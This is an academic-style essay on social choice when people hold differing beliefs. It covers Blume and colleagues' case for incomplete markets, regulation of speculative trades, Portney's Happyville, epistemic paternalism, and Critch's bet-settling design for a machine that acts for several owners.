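Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, question the common view that more markets are better. In a complete market, people can buy a contract on every possible course of events, so they can bet on all their disagreements. Suppose two traders disagree about the probability of any such course. Blume and colleagues prove that if an outcome is efficient by the traders' own beliefs and leaves both with something to consume, it cannot be efficient under any single true probability.

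The losses can build up over time. Suppose A and B start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility, and bet every period using their usual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for state 1. If state 1 occurs in 60 of the first 100 periods, A then consumes about 3,300 times as much as B, even though B was only moderately wrong and thought every bet was a good one. By contrast, if people are equally patient and the outcome is efficient under the true probabilities, the consumption of anyone who had a share at the start never dwindles towards zero.

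A ban on betting would not necessarily benefit everyone. In a one-period example from Blume and colleagues, A and B divide one unit of a good. The market gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. Judged by the true probability of state 1, an equal split in both states makes both better off only if that probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If it is 0.6, A does better in the market and B does worse. A planner that adds their logarithmic utilities prefers the equal split whatever the true probability, because ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 is greater than ln 0.6 + ln 0.4. The planner's case for restricting the market therefore depends on weighing B's loss from the market against A's gain, which the ex post criterion allows but a search for unanimous improvements doesn't.

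Blume and colleagues know of no convincing general way to measure welfare when beliefs differ. They simulate economies with various restrictions and examine how wide a range of true probabilities each restriction would help under. They think a wide range makes a strong initial case for the restriction. Crès and Tvede (2018) report in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* that combining limits on the available assets, limits on borrowing and taxes on transactions can bring substantial gains in such simulations.

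Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, asks why society should stop two investors from trading when both know they are doing so purely because they disagree, and nobody else is harmed. He also asks why policy should treat beliefs differently from everything else that shapes people's attitudes to risk. According to Crès and Tvede, part of his argument is that observation can't distinguish beliefs from these other influences. Someone who bets heavily on rain may think rain likely, or may simply need money more when it rains. The second person is buying insurance, and a rule against speculation would leave him worse off. To tell the two apart, the planner needs evidence beyond their trading records, which is sometimes available, such as the records of people who invest in their own employer.

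### A regulator that has to approve everything

Crès and Tvede imagine a regulator that knows the traders' beliefs and wants to block harmful speculation without obstructing useful trade. They propose three conditions for it:

- It approves any trade between people with the same beliefs.
- If it approves several separate trades, each within a group that shares a belief, it also approves them when they arrive together as one package.
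- If it approves a package of two unrelated trades, it also approves either of them alone.

They prove that a regulator meeting all three must approve every trade the participants want. Their proof uses the fact that the same package can be divided in different ways, as with these four traders.

| Trader | Probability of state 1 | Money before, in states 1 and 2 | Money after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
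| Cai | 2/3 | 2, 0.1 | 1, 1.1 |
| Bill | 1/3 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Djal | 1/3 | 0.1, 2 | 1.1, 1 |

Ann and Bill don't mind risk, but Cai and Djal do, and Cai and Djal each face near ruin in one state. Ann can trade with Cai, who shares her belief, and Bill can trade with Djal. The first condition requires the regulator to approve each trade, and the second requires it to approve the two together. But each person would end up with the same amount of money as under those two trades if Ann traded with Bill and Cai with Djal instead. By the third condition, the regulator must then approve Ann's trade with Bill on its own, which is the oil bet.

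Crès and Tvede expect the second condition to be the controversial one, since No-Betting Pareto violates it. No single probability would make both Ann and Bill gain from the package, so it fails the No-Betting Pareto test even though each same-belief trade passes. Crès and Tvede defend the condition by pointing out that people constantly act on incompatible beliefs. For example, some people observe a religion and others don't. No single probability that God exists would justify both choices, yet nobody thinks this entitles the state to interfere.

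The third condition is the weaker one. The package is useful because it saves Cai and Djal from ruin, which requires somebody to take the other side of their trades. Without Cai and Djal, only a bet between Ann and Bill remains. For a planner that adds utilities, the package raises the total by about 1.7 in either state, all of it from Cai and Djal, while the bet between Ann and Bill adds nothing. The planner would approve the package but refuse the bet if the bet cost even a cent to arrange.

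Such a planner satisfies the second condition, since the gains from separate trades add up, but it violates the first. It may refuse a trade between two people who share a belief if it thinks the belief is wrong and the trade would do more harm than good. Crès and Tvede rule out this case by assuming that their regulator has no information of its own about the states.

Their result still matters in practice. A clearing house, which settles trades between many parties, records where the money started and ended, and its bookkeeping can make it arbitrary who traded with whom. If a regulator bans only trades between people who disagree, Ann will look for a partner like Cai. That does no harm when Cai needs the insurance. But a rule based on pairs of traders, rather than on how everyone's risks change, is easy to evade.

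### Trouble in Happyville

In "Trouble in Happyville" (1992), the economist Paul Portney asks the reader to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance contaminates the drinking water, and every resident believes it may be causing cancer. Each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world have tested the substance and would stake their reputations on it being harmless. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened.

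The tests for speculation don't rule out the treatment plant. The residents share their beliefs and interests, so their agreement isn't spurious. The plant passes the No-Betting test because the residents' shared probability justifies it. Any mixture of identical beliefs is that same belief, so the plant also passes the belief-neutral test, unless the planner includes the experts' opinion in the mixtures. A planner can refuse the plant only by using a probability that no resident holds. Whether overriding the residents' fear would wrong them is separate from whether it would make them better off.

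The $1,000 may pay for several things, though. Suppose $300 is for avoiding the cancer that residents expect, $400 is for relief from worry, and $300 is for the bottled water they would no longer buy. If the experts are right, the first benefit is close to zero. The other two are real whether or not the substance causes cancer, because a frightened resident loses sleep and buys bottled water either way. A planner that evaluates outcomes has to include them, so it values the plant at about $700 per resident and builds it if it costs $600. If only $200 were for relief from worry and $500 were for avoiding cancer, the plant would be worth about $500 and the planner would not build it.

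Olof Johansson-Stenman's "Mad cows, terrorism and junk food" (2008) makes this distinction in general terms. In his framework, people's well-being depends on the objective risk, because it determines how many of them come to harm, and also on the risk they perceive, because fear is a form of suffering. In a simple version, the benefit to each person of a safety measure is

(r − r′) · L + D(s) − D(s′)

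where r and r′ are the objective risk before and after the measure, L is the loss if the harm occurs, s and s′ are the perceived risks, and D is the distress they cause. The members' probabilities therefore return to the planner's calculation as facts about how people feel.

A cheap plant that did nothing would bring the residents the same $700 of benefits as a real one, provided they trusted it. A planner that considers only welfare can object to the sham because people may discover it and trust officials even less, but not because it is a lie. Counting fear also rewards anyone who spreads it, since a successful scare makes the planner more willing to pay for the measure that ends it. A planner that expects more scares may therefore do better to discount present distress somewhat, to avoid encouraging people to frighten others.

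### How people's reactions change the answer

In Happyville, either everybody gets the plant or nobody does, but with food, medicines or swimming beaches, people choose their own exposure based on the risk they perceive. François Salanié and Nicolas Treich studied this kind of problem in "Regulation in Happyville" (2009). As with the flood warning that people ignore, the regulator has to allow for people's mistaken beliefs and may have reason to regulate more strictly because of them.

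Suppose a resident who eats x units of local fish gets a benefit of 10x − x²/2, and each unit of fish actually causes 1 unit of expected harm. If she thinks the harm is s per unit, she eats 10 − s units. Cleaning the river would halve both the actual harm and her estimate of it.

| Harm she perceives per unit | Fish eaten before and after | Gain from cleaning, by expert risk | Gain from cleaning, by perceived risk |
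|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (exaggerated) | 4, 7 | 14 | 16.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 9, 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0 (ignored) | 10, 10 | 5 | 0 |

If cleaning the river costs 10 per resident, a planner that uses expert risk will pay for it when the resident exaggerates the danger but not when she judges it correctly. The fish is equally dangerous in both cases, but when she exaggerates the danger she goes without food that is good for her on balance, and cleaning leads her to eat it again. Cleaning is also worth slightly more when she ignores the danger than when she judges it correctly, because she eats more fish and so cleaning reduces her exposure by more. The planners who use expert and perceived risk nearly agree when she exaggerates the danger and differ most when she ignores it, which is the reverse of what Happyville suggests.

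If the planner could persuade the frightened resident that the true harm is 1, she would eat 9 units instead of 4 and gain 12.5 without any cleaning. Persuasion is therefore better than the clean-up unless it costs nearly as much. But Portney's residents have already heard the experts and don't believe them. If they also don't believe that the clean-up has worked, they will go on eating 4 units, and cleaning will be worth only 2 to each of them.

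## The charge of epistemic paternalism

If the director refuses them a treatment plant, the residents of Happyville could object without arguing over who is right about the water. They could say that the water and the money are theirs, and that they have made up their own minds about the danger. This is a charge of epistemic paternalism, because the director shares the residents' wish to stay healthy and disagrees with them only about the facts.

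### Ends, means and beliefs

Gerald Dworkin gives the best-known definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes this is for the other's good.

A government that declines to build a bridge interferes with nobody's liberty, so this definition misses much of what a planner does. Several philosophers have dropped the interference condition. In one of their examples, a student, Martha, acts paternalistically when she refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary will benefit from solving it alone. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, calls a policy paternalist if it aims to replace a person's judgement about what to do with the policy maker's, for that person's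 benefit, on a matter that is properly the person's to decide. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, requires instead that the policy stem from or express a negative judgement about people's ability to make decisions. On either account, a planner can be paternalistic by refusing to build a bridge.

Motorcyclists ride without helmets for different reasons. One may care more about the wind in his hair than about safety, and a helmet law overrides his ends. Another may care more about safety but go bareheaded because his friends do, in which case the law overrides only his choice of means. A third may be careful in everything but think a crash so unlikely that a helmet isn't worth the discomfort, and the law overrides his belief about the risk.

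Dworkin groups mistakes about means with mistakes about facts, and a "weak" paternalist may correct both but must leave people's ends alone. She may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float down, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A planner that keeps the members' utilities and replaces only their probabilities is at most a weak paternalist. But the man who expects to float has a plainly false belief, while other disagreements are harder to settle. The careful motorcyclist may put his chance of a crash this year at 1 in 1,000 when the planner puts it at 1 in 100. Both expect a year without a crash, so such a year would do little to show whose estimate is better.

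Le Grand (2018), in *Future Imperfect*, would protect beliefs of this kind. He imagines Jane, an 18-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. If a government agency thinks she underestimates the risk of cancer, it should give her its own assessment and let her decide. The agency may go further only if her reasoning is at fault, for instance because she can't imagine what it is like to be 65 and ill. Le Grand's agency would therefore correct Jane's estimate of how bad the illness will be but not her estimate of how likely it is, whereas the ex post planner does the reverse.

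His reason is that information doesn't make up for a lack of imagination. But he and Bill New also list limited technical ability and limited objectivity among the failures of reasoning, and these can distort a probability just as badly. Jane may read the correct figures and still be sure that she won't get cancer. If the agency may intervene when she can't imagine being ill, it is not clear why it must not intervene when she can't apply a statistic to herself.

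### Interfering with people's inquiry

Philosophers usually use "epistemic paternalism" to mean interfering with people's inquiry for their own epistemic good, rather than evaluating their choices with a planner's probabilities. Alvin Goldman introduced the topic in 1991 with cases such as a judge who keeps evidence from a jury because the jurors would probably give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 account covers any interference with a person's inquiry that is done without consulting them and aims to improve what they believe or know. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, thinks consultation is the wrong test, since one could ask people, hear them refuse, and go ahead anyway. She requires a lack of consent instead, and adds that the interference must be intentional and significant, which excludes cases such as a talkative neighbour.

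Jackson finds that pure cases of epistemic paternalism are rare. The judge mainly wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and would not care about the jurors' beliefs if they didn't affect the verdict. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why better beliefs are worth the interference. If they are worth it because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism looks like ordinary paternalism that works through beliefs.

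The ex post planner doesn't interfere with inquiry. It lets the members read, argue and believe what they like, then decides without deferring to them. Jackson roughly divides paternalism into an ordinary kind, which aims at people's actions, and an epistemic kind, which aims at their beliefs. By that division, the planner's paternalism is ordinary. The charge against it is epistemic in the broader sense that the planner acts for people's good based on its own view of the facts instead of theirs.

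### A climb and a flood barrier

The charge has three premises:

- People have authority over choices that affect only themselves.
- This authority includes acting on their own view of the risks.
- The ex post planner sets that view aside, even when all the members want the same thing.

If all three are true, the planner takes over a decision that belongs to the members.

A private gamble fits the premises best. Suppose a climber wants to go up a mountain path alone. Compared with staying at home, a safe climb is worth 5 to her and an accident is worth −60. She puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100, so she expects to gain 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 60 = 4.35. The planner puts it at 1 in 10, which gives her an expected loss of 1.5.

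The planner therefore ranks staying at home above the climb. But ranking options doesn't coerce anyone, and a person who thinks the climb is a bad bet can still help the climber. Mongin allows the person who applies a social criterion to be either a policy maker or a moral observer with no power.

A planner that has power must also describe its options fully. "She stays at home" and "a ranger makes her turn back" are different outcomes. If the humiliation of being stopped lowers her utility by 2, it outweighs the expected loss of 1.5 from letting her go, and the ex post criterion itself ranks letting her go above stopping her.

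This reply makes her freedom depend on a calculation. If the planner puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 5, it calculates that the climb gives her an expected loss of 8, and it sends the ranger. People who hold a strict form of the first premise will say that overriding her authority over her own life is not a harm to be weighed against other harms. Dworkin notes that Kantians often hold such a view. People with this view can still accept the ex post criterion for ranking outcomes, but they must add a limit on what the planner may do about private choices, however bad it thinks those choices are.

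The second premise is weaker than it looks. John Stuart Mill thought it right to seize a man about to step onto a broken bridge if there was no time to warn him. "Soft" paternalists extend this idea and allow the state to intervene only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. If the man knows the bridge is broken and still wants to cross, they let him. But acting knowledgeably could require the climber either to have seen the accident figures or to believe what they support. On the first reading, she may climb once the ranger has shown her the figures. On the second, the ranger may hold her until she changes her mind, which leaves her little authority to act on her own view.

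With a public work, the first premise no longer applies to any one member. In the earlier example, both members vote against a flood barrier that costs each of them 4, and the planner builds it to spare the riverside member a loss of 100. By the planner's estimate of the risk, 1 in 10, the riverside member gains 6 and the hillside member loses 4. The planner overrides both members for the riverside member's good. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, where the people interfered with include some whom the interference isn't meant to protect. The hillside member could object to paying for someone else's safety even if he agreed with the planner about the flood risk.

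Defenders of the ex post criterion can add that a joint choice has to rest on somebody's probability. Suppose two neighbours live by a river, and one puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 5 and the other at 1 in 100. A flood barrier would protect both or neither. The first expects a net gain of 16 from it and the second a net loss of 3, so whether or not it is built, the decision will go against one neighbour's estimate of the risk.

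This shows that neither neighbour can have authority to act on a private view, but not that the planner needs a probability of its own. The town could hold a vote, or an ex ante planner could add 16 and −3, get 13, and build. The reply is also weaker when everyone votes the same way, as in the original example, because the members have then already reached a joint decision without anyone settling the odds.

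### Disrespect for people as reasoners

Seana Shiffrin holds that paternalism is, at its core, one person substituting her judgement for another's because she considers her own superior. Many philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it seems to involve a low opinion of others.

A planner can depart from people's beliefs without having a low opinion of the people. In the card game with the joker, Alice and Bob reason perfectly from what each has seen, and the planner refuses their losing bet only because it knows more. This refusal isn't paternalistic on MacKay's definition.

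When members' beliefs are incompatible, the planner can say even less about them. It can tell Joe and Bob that they can't both be right about the pillow without saying which of them is wrong. Joe may answer that he knew this all along, and that Bob is wrong. The planner can't treat both men as authorities on pillows when they disagree this way, but each still has a right to spend his own $100 foolishly.

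Sometimes the planner does think that people reason badly, as when employees put their savings into their employer's shares. If the evidence supports this opinion, merely holding it does not seem to wrong them. Sheintul (2026) argues in *False-Belief Paternalism* that the paternalist's belief helps explain the wrong only when it underestimates how well the other person can run her life. On this view, the complaint about disrespect applies only to a planner that has misjudged the members. Even if people owe each other a presumption of competence, so that a planner needs stronger evidence to conclude that the climber is careless than that a rope is frayed, a careful planner could meet that higher standard.

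Shiffrin's objection goes further, because it applies even when the judgement being imposed really is superior. The climber can complain that the ranger made her decision for her, even if he was right about the path. The objection applies to every planner that acts on its own probability in a matter that belongs to one member, however good the probability is. It has much less force against the barrier, since the riverside member's judgement would otherwise also determine how the hillside member's money is used.

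### A planner that may be wrong

According to Hausman, a policy maker who wants to improve people's choices must know what they are likely to choose, that a better choice is available, and that some policy would lead them to it. He thinks the second requirement is the hardest for liberals, who try not to impose a view of the good life.

Economists have traditionally avoided the difficulty by assuming that people prefer what they choose and are better off with what they prefer. These assumptions make paternalism impossible, since any interference would make people worse off. Hausman rejects them because someone with false beliefs about the alternatives may easily prefer the worse one. Hédoin (2015) recounts in *Normative Economics and Paternalism* that Harsanyi dealt with this problem by counting only people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have after careful thought and with all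 the relevant information.

Hausman thinks it is hopeless to base policy on true preferences, because no official could discover them. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, adds that they may have little to do with a person's present interests. If she already knew everything, she might not want to read, but that doesn't show how much she benefits from reading now. The ex post planner has a smaller task than Harsanyi's planner, since it replaces only the members' probabilities and doesn't have to imagine how fully informed people would live.

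Evaluating choices with the planner's probabilities still requires the members' utilities. Hausman thinks that in practice paternalists rely on a "folk theory" of well-being, a set of rough truths such as that pain is generally bad and that health usually matters more than sweets. If the planner puts the probability of an accident at 1 in 10, the climb ranks below staying at home only if an accident would be more than nine times as bad for the climber as a safe climb would be good. By her own figures, it would be twelve times as bad. The planner can learn from a folk theory that broken legs are bad, but not whether they are nine or twelve times as bad as missing this climb. Even a planner with an excellent forecast can therefore be mistaken about what is better for the climber.

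Hausman concludes that policy can correct only general or systematic failures of judgement. The motorists discussed earlier, who each thought they would be the last to crash, show such a failure, because the accepted number of crashes shows that most such groups of drivers are overconfident. One climber's opinion of one path is neither general nor systematic, so by Hausman's standard policy can't correct it.

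A planner's fallibility is no objection to using its probability if the probability already reflects it. Members make mistakes too, and a planner that doubts its hydrologist can adjust its probability to allow for that doubt. The planner may still be overconfident, and this matters more for a planner than for a member. A thousand climbers who judge their own paths will make many different mistakes, and the others can learn from them. A planner that judges every path for them may make the same mistake a thousand times, and if it keeps everyone at home, nobody will discover that it was wrong.

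### When the members have heard the evidence

Le Grand's advice to inform people first seems to answer much of the charge, since the members then decide for themselves. Suppose ten fishermen share a boat and all want to sail during the storm season. Each gains 10 from the trip in calm weather and loses 90 in a storm. They put the chance of a storm at 1 in 20, so each expects to gain 5. The planner puts it at 1 in 5 and expects each of them to lose 10. They still want to sail after the planner shows them its weather records.

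The planner should listen to the men's reasons as well as present its own evidence. They may say that a sandbar now shelters the bay, and that the records come from the years before it formed. The planner should then revise its estimate. If the chance of a storm that reaches the boat falls to 0.08, it expects each man to gain 2 and agrees that they should sail.

Suppose instead that the planner had already allowed for the sandbar, and that the fishermen don't find the records convincing. The usual replies then fail. The fishermen share the same belief, so nobody can say that some of them must be wrong because they contradict each other. They already have a common probability for their joint choice, so they don't need the planner's. Their choice affects nobody else, apart from whoever would have to rescue them. Joel Feinberg held that everyone must respect a voluntary choice if the people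 making it have been informed and had flaws in their reasoning pointed out. A planner with the power to keep the boat in port can answer only that its probability is better and that ten lives matter more than the fishermen's authority over them. A planner that only ranks the options can still consider the trip a mistake.

Informing people can also raise objections. MacKay cites George Tsai's observation that someone may offer reasons out of distrust in another person's ability to find and weigh them. Le Grand thinks providing information isn't paternalistic, because it leaves the judgement to the recipient. His argument is convincing if the fishermen get the whole record. But if the planner leaves out the one year when its forecast failed badly, so that the fishermen don't make too much of it, it is practising epistemic paternalism in Goldman's sense.

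Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, warns that selecting evidence this way has side effects, because pieces of evidence interact and people use the same piece to judge many questions. The fishermen might later rely on the edited record when deciding how far to trust a forecast of fog. Joshi concludes that a planner must understand other people's evidence unusually well before it can justify interfering. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, argues that experts aren't the people best fitted to interfere with others' inquiry. If that is right, forecasting well isn't enough to justify a planner's interference.

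### The uses of declaring people mistaken

Suppose the mayor's brother owns the firm that would build the flood barrier. If the honest estimate of the chance of a flood is 0.06, the mayor needs to report only 0.09 to pass the 0.08 threshold for building it, and one dry season won't prove him wrong. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, the two members' shared opposition would have stopped him. The ex post criterion removes this protection whenever the decision depends on the planner's probability. It leaves little room for abuse in cases like the duel, because a planner with equal weights would not favor the duel at any probability.

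Hausman warns that a government with the power to correct people's choices may use it to do harm, and that people it protects from their own mistakes may become worse at managing their lives. An ex ante planner faces a different temptation, which is to get its way by changing what the members believe. Edward Glaeser, writing for the Cato Institute in 2006, argues that states can do this effectively. He reports that religious belief is extremely low in the former Warsaw Pact countries, where attacking it was a stated aim of the schools. He also reports that 60 per cent of Americans and 26 per cent of Europeans think the poor are lazy, although poor Americans generally work harder than poor Europeans. A mayor who has to win over both members will be tempted to frighten them about the river. If he can ignore their opinions, he will be tempted to adjust his own beliefs instead.

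Expected utility offers a partial safeguard against manipulation, because it requires the planner to use the same probability in every decision. If the mayor reports 0.09 when he wants the barrier, he must also use 0.09 when a friend applies to build houses on the water meadow. The town can make this requirement harder to evade by choosing its forecaster before anyone proposes a project. The risk of manipulation is a reason not to give power to a planner whose probability nobody can check, but it doesn't show that a well-founded probability is objectionable.

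### Who authorised the planner?

Even an accurate and disinterested planner may have no right to decide for the members. This complaint applies equally to an ex ante planner that nobody appointed. It doesn't apply to a moral observer, who needs no authority to conclude that the town would be better off with the barrier. As in Mongin's story of the bridge, one can believe both that the members' choice is bad for them and that they are entitled to make it.

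Hédoin suggests that paternalism is compatible with liberal principles if reasonable people can recognise their own failures and voluntarily consent to a collective rule that will sometimes go against their preferences. For example, the town could set up a flood board and agree in advance to build whatever it recommends. But the hydrologist may vote for the board because he expects it to overrule the boatman, while the boatman expects it to overrule the hydrologist. In that case their agreement is poor evidence that the board will benefit them both. It can still give the board authority, because people are bound by their consent even if they expected different results.

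The economist Robert Sugden objects to advising a planner at all. As Thoma explains, *The Community of Advantage* (2018) argues that welfare economists should address each citizen rather than the state, and show her that a proposal serves her interests as she sees them. Sugden measures welfare without judging outcomes, counting people as better off when they gain options and lose none. This measure doesn't settle whether the flood barrier makes people better off, because the barrier adds protection but takes away the money that pays for it.

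Sugden's objection also counts against an ex ante planner, since no single citizen has a reason to care about the sum of everyone's expected utilities. It seems more favourable to the ex ante Pareto principle, because an economist can tell each member separately that a unanimously preferred option serves his or her interests. But the earlier prospect h is a difficult case, because no shared probability could justify it to both A and B. An economist can honestly tell each of them that h is a gain by his or her own beliefs, but can't sincerely advise both to accept it.

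Thoma thinks economists can defer to people's own interests without adopting Sugden's measure. She defends an approach by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who follow people's choices except where these are clearly mistakes. Her example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who picks a worse dessert because she doesn't know that mince pies contain no meat. Overruling that choice respects what she wants, and she would agree once she learned what was in the pies. The approach does not justify a planner in overruling the fishermen, who have seen the evidence and have not made a clear mistake.

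A trade can sometimes do what the planner wanted without overruling anyone. In a story Le Grand adapts from Sugden, Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine she doesn't want, and her father expects her to like it when she is older. He could forbid her to sell it, for her own good. Instead he buys it from her cheaply and sells it back years later at a higher price, and she willingly accepts both deals.

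If we treat units of utility as money, the hydrologist could make the town a similar offer. He pays each member 4.1 to accept the barrier, which costs each of them 4. In return, the riverside member promises to pay him 90 if the river ever rises high enough that it would have flooded her without the barrier. If it doesn't, both members are 0.1 better off. If it does, the barrier saves her 100 and she is 10.1 better off after paying him. He spends 8.2 and, at his own estimate of 1 in 10, expects to get back 9. The members need not change their minds about the river, and he bears the loss if he is wrong. A government could offer the same terms, but if it raised the 8.2 by taxing the two members, they would bear the loss instead.

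## An AI system that acts for several people

The hydrologist's offer lets him and the town bet on the river instead of agreeing about it. A designer can build such bets into a machine that acts for several people. Suppose two companies share a security system, or a family shares a household robot, and the owners disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. The designer can make the machine judge each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs, or make it score outcomes with its own probabilities, as the ex post criterion requires. In the second case, the machine is the planner and its owners are the members.

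### A machine that settles bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what the first design has to look like. Before the machine starts, its two owners choose a policy, a complete rule for what it will do after any series of observations. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy would give both owners a higher expected utility, each according to their own beliefs.

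His theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are two starting weights, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that after any observations h the machine chooses the action a that maximises

w_A · P_A(h) · E_A(a) + w_B · P_B(h) · E_B(a)

Here w_A is A's starting weight, P_A(h) is the probability that A gave in advance to the observations h, and E_A(a) is the utility that A would expect from action a after learning h. P_A takes the machine's past actions as given, so predicting those actions does not raise an owner's weight. The formula amounts to updating the weights after each observation by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1.

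In the proof, the machine can pick between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex region, and every Pareto optimal pair maximises some weighted sum of the two. Critch then imagines a coin that comes up for A with probability w_A. If it does, the world works as A believes and only A's utility matters; otherwise, the same is true of B. The weighted sum is expected utility in this imaginary world, where the best policy keeps revising the probability that the coin came up for A as evidence comes in. This revised probability is A's new weight.

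Critch admits that the coin is a fiction. It ties how the world works to whose wishes ought to count, which many people would regard as a confusion. But if the machine doesn't behave as if the coin were real, there will be another policy that both owners would have preferred.

If the owners share the same beliefs, the machine always multiplies their weights by the same number, so their relative weights never change and the machine maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If their beliefs differ, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the machine ranks the same outcomes differently in different states, as it does in Mongin and Pivato's one-shot version of these weights.

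### A bet on rain

Suppose the machine will divide one unit of some good between A and B tomorrow, after seeing whether it rains. A gives rain a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their share, and A and B start with equal weights.

If it rains, the machine multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If it stays dry, the machine multiplies the original weights by 0.1 and 0.7, which gives 0.125 and 0.875 after rescaling. With logarithmic utility, the weighted sum of utilities is highest when each owner's share equals his or her weight.

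| | Rain | No rain | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet: shares of A and B | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.875 | −0.47 | −0.51 |
| Equal split: shares of A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Bet: total utility | −1.67 | −2.21 | | |
| Equal split: total utility | −1.39 | −1.39 | | |

A's expected utility from the bet is 0.9 × ln 0.75 + 0.1 × ln 0.125, or about −0.47. B's is 0.3 × ln 0.25 + 0.7 × ln 0.875, or about −0.51. Both prefer the bet to an equal split. A machine that maximises expected total utility with its own probability chooses the equal split, whatever that probability is, because that option gives a higher total in both states.

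The bet therefore resembles the earlier prospect h. A gains from it in expectation only if the chance of rain is above about 0.77, and B only if it is below about 0.45. If the chance is really 0.6, both would do better with the equal split.

The owners can bet on a fact that doesn't otherwise matter to them. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. Critch proves that no machine with fixed weights can do as well for both. Giving one person the whole cake lowers total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour, so a machine that adds utilities would cut the cake in half.

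### Which machine the owners would choose

A and B would both agree to share the bet-settling machine. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider this a serious advantage. Owners who can't agree on a shared machine may each get their own, and if the owners are nations, this could start an arms race that leaves less time to make the systems safe. A government can apply the ex post criterion to citizens who dislike it, but a shared machine can benefit its owners only if they agree to share it.

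But the bet's appeal is partly an illusion. A values the bet as much as a guaranteed share of about 0.63, and B as much as a guaranteed share of about 0.60, so together they act as if there were 1.23 units to divide, when there is only one. Suppose each could be sure of getting 0.55 with a separate machine. Both would still choose the shared machine and its bet, giving up a total of 1.1 units to divide 1. Each expects to be better off, given their own beliefs, but together they end up with less whatever the weather.

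Owners may also accept an equal split. If separate machines would leave each of them with only 0.4 of a unit, both would accept a shared machine that divides the good equally. The bet-settling design is necessary for their agreement only if at least one of them has an alternative better than half a unit. Owners who want to bet can also do so privately after the machine has divided the good, unless their contract forbids it.

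Once the rain has come, B has a reason to regret signing. Critch and Russell say that their approach could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested what the losing owner would expect beforehand. They put a simulated agent on a grid representing a frozen lake, with one goal for each owner. The first owner believes that every move succeeds, while the second believes that the ice makes 1 move in 5 go wrong.

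When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight moves. Each success multiplied the second owner's weight by 0.8 and left the first owner's unchanged, so eight successes increased the first owner's relative weight about sixfold. When Desai and colleagues ran the same policy on slippery ice, the first move failed. The first owner had called this impossible, so his weight permanently fell to zero.

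They also ran 100 simulations at each step to estimate what the losing owner would still expect to get. On the firm ice, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Their experiment shows when the temptation would arise, but no people took part, so it can't show how many would give in.

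A conference referee who reviewed *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would agree to such a policy, because in practice they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them. That objection is weaker when A and B sign than after it rains. At signing they have equal weights and each expects to win, so neither has much reason to call the bet unfair.

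### What happens to an owner who predicts badly

The weights apply to all the machine's decisions, not just those about the weather. Suppose A and B each give every day the same chance of rain as before, regardless of the weather on earlier days. After three wet days in a row, A's weight is 27 times B's, and B has less than 4 per cent of the total. If the machine then has to decide how to furnish a room they share, B's wishes hardly count because B was wrong about the rain.

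The rule can also reduce one owner's weight far more than another's for errors of the same size. Suppose it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, so that A's probability was too high by 0.3 and B's was too low by 0.3. Each wet day multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 3, and each dry day multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 7. After 100 days, B's weight is about 150,000 times A's. A loses more because A was closer to certainty, and the rule reduces weight most for people who are nearly certain and wrong. The same thing happens in the complete markets that Blume and colleagues studied, but a losing trader there can stop betting, while the machine's owners have agreed in advance not to.

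A machine that uses its own probability doesn't reduce anyone's weight for making a bad forecast. B would keep half of every unit and an equal say about the room. The drawback is that B's beliefs count only as evidence, even when B is right and the machine is wrong.

### What the owners have to disclose

Critch's theorem assumes that the owners' beliefs are common knowledge and that neither owner wants to revise her own. This excludes cases like the card game with the joker. Critch suggests that an owner might offer some of her weight in exchange for learning what the other has seen, but he leaves the terms of such a trade to later work.

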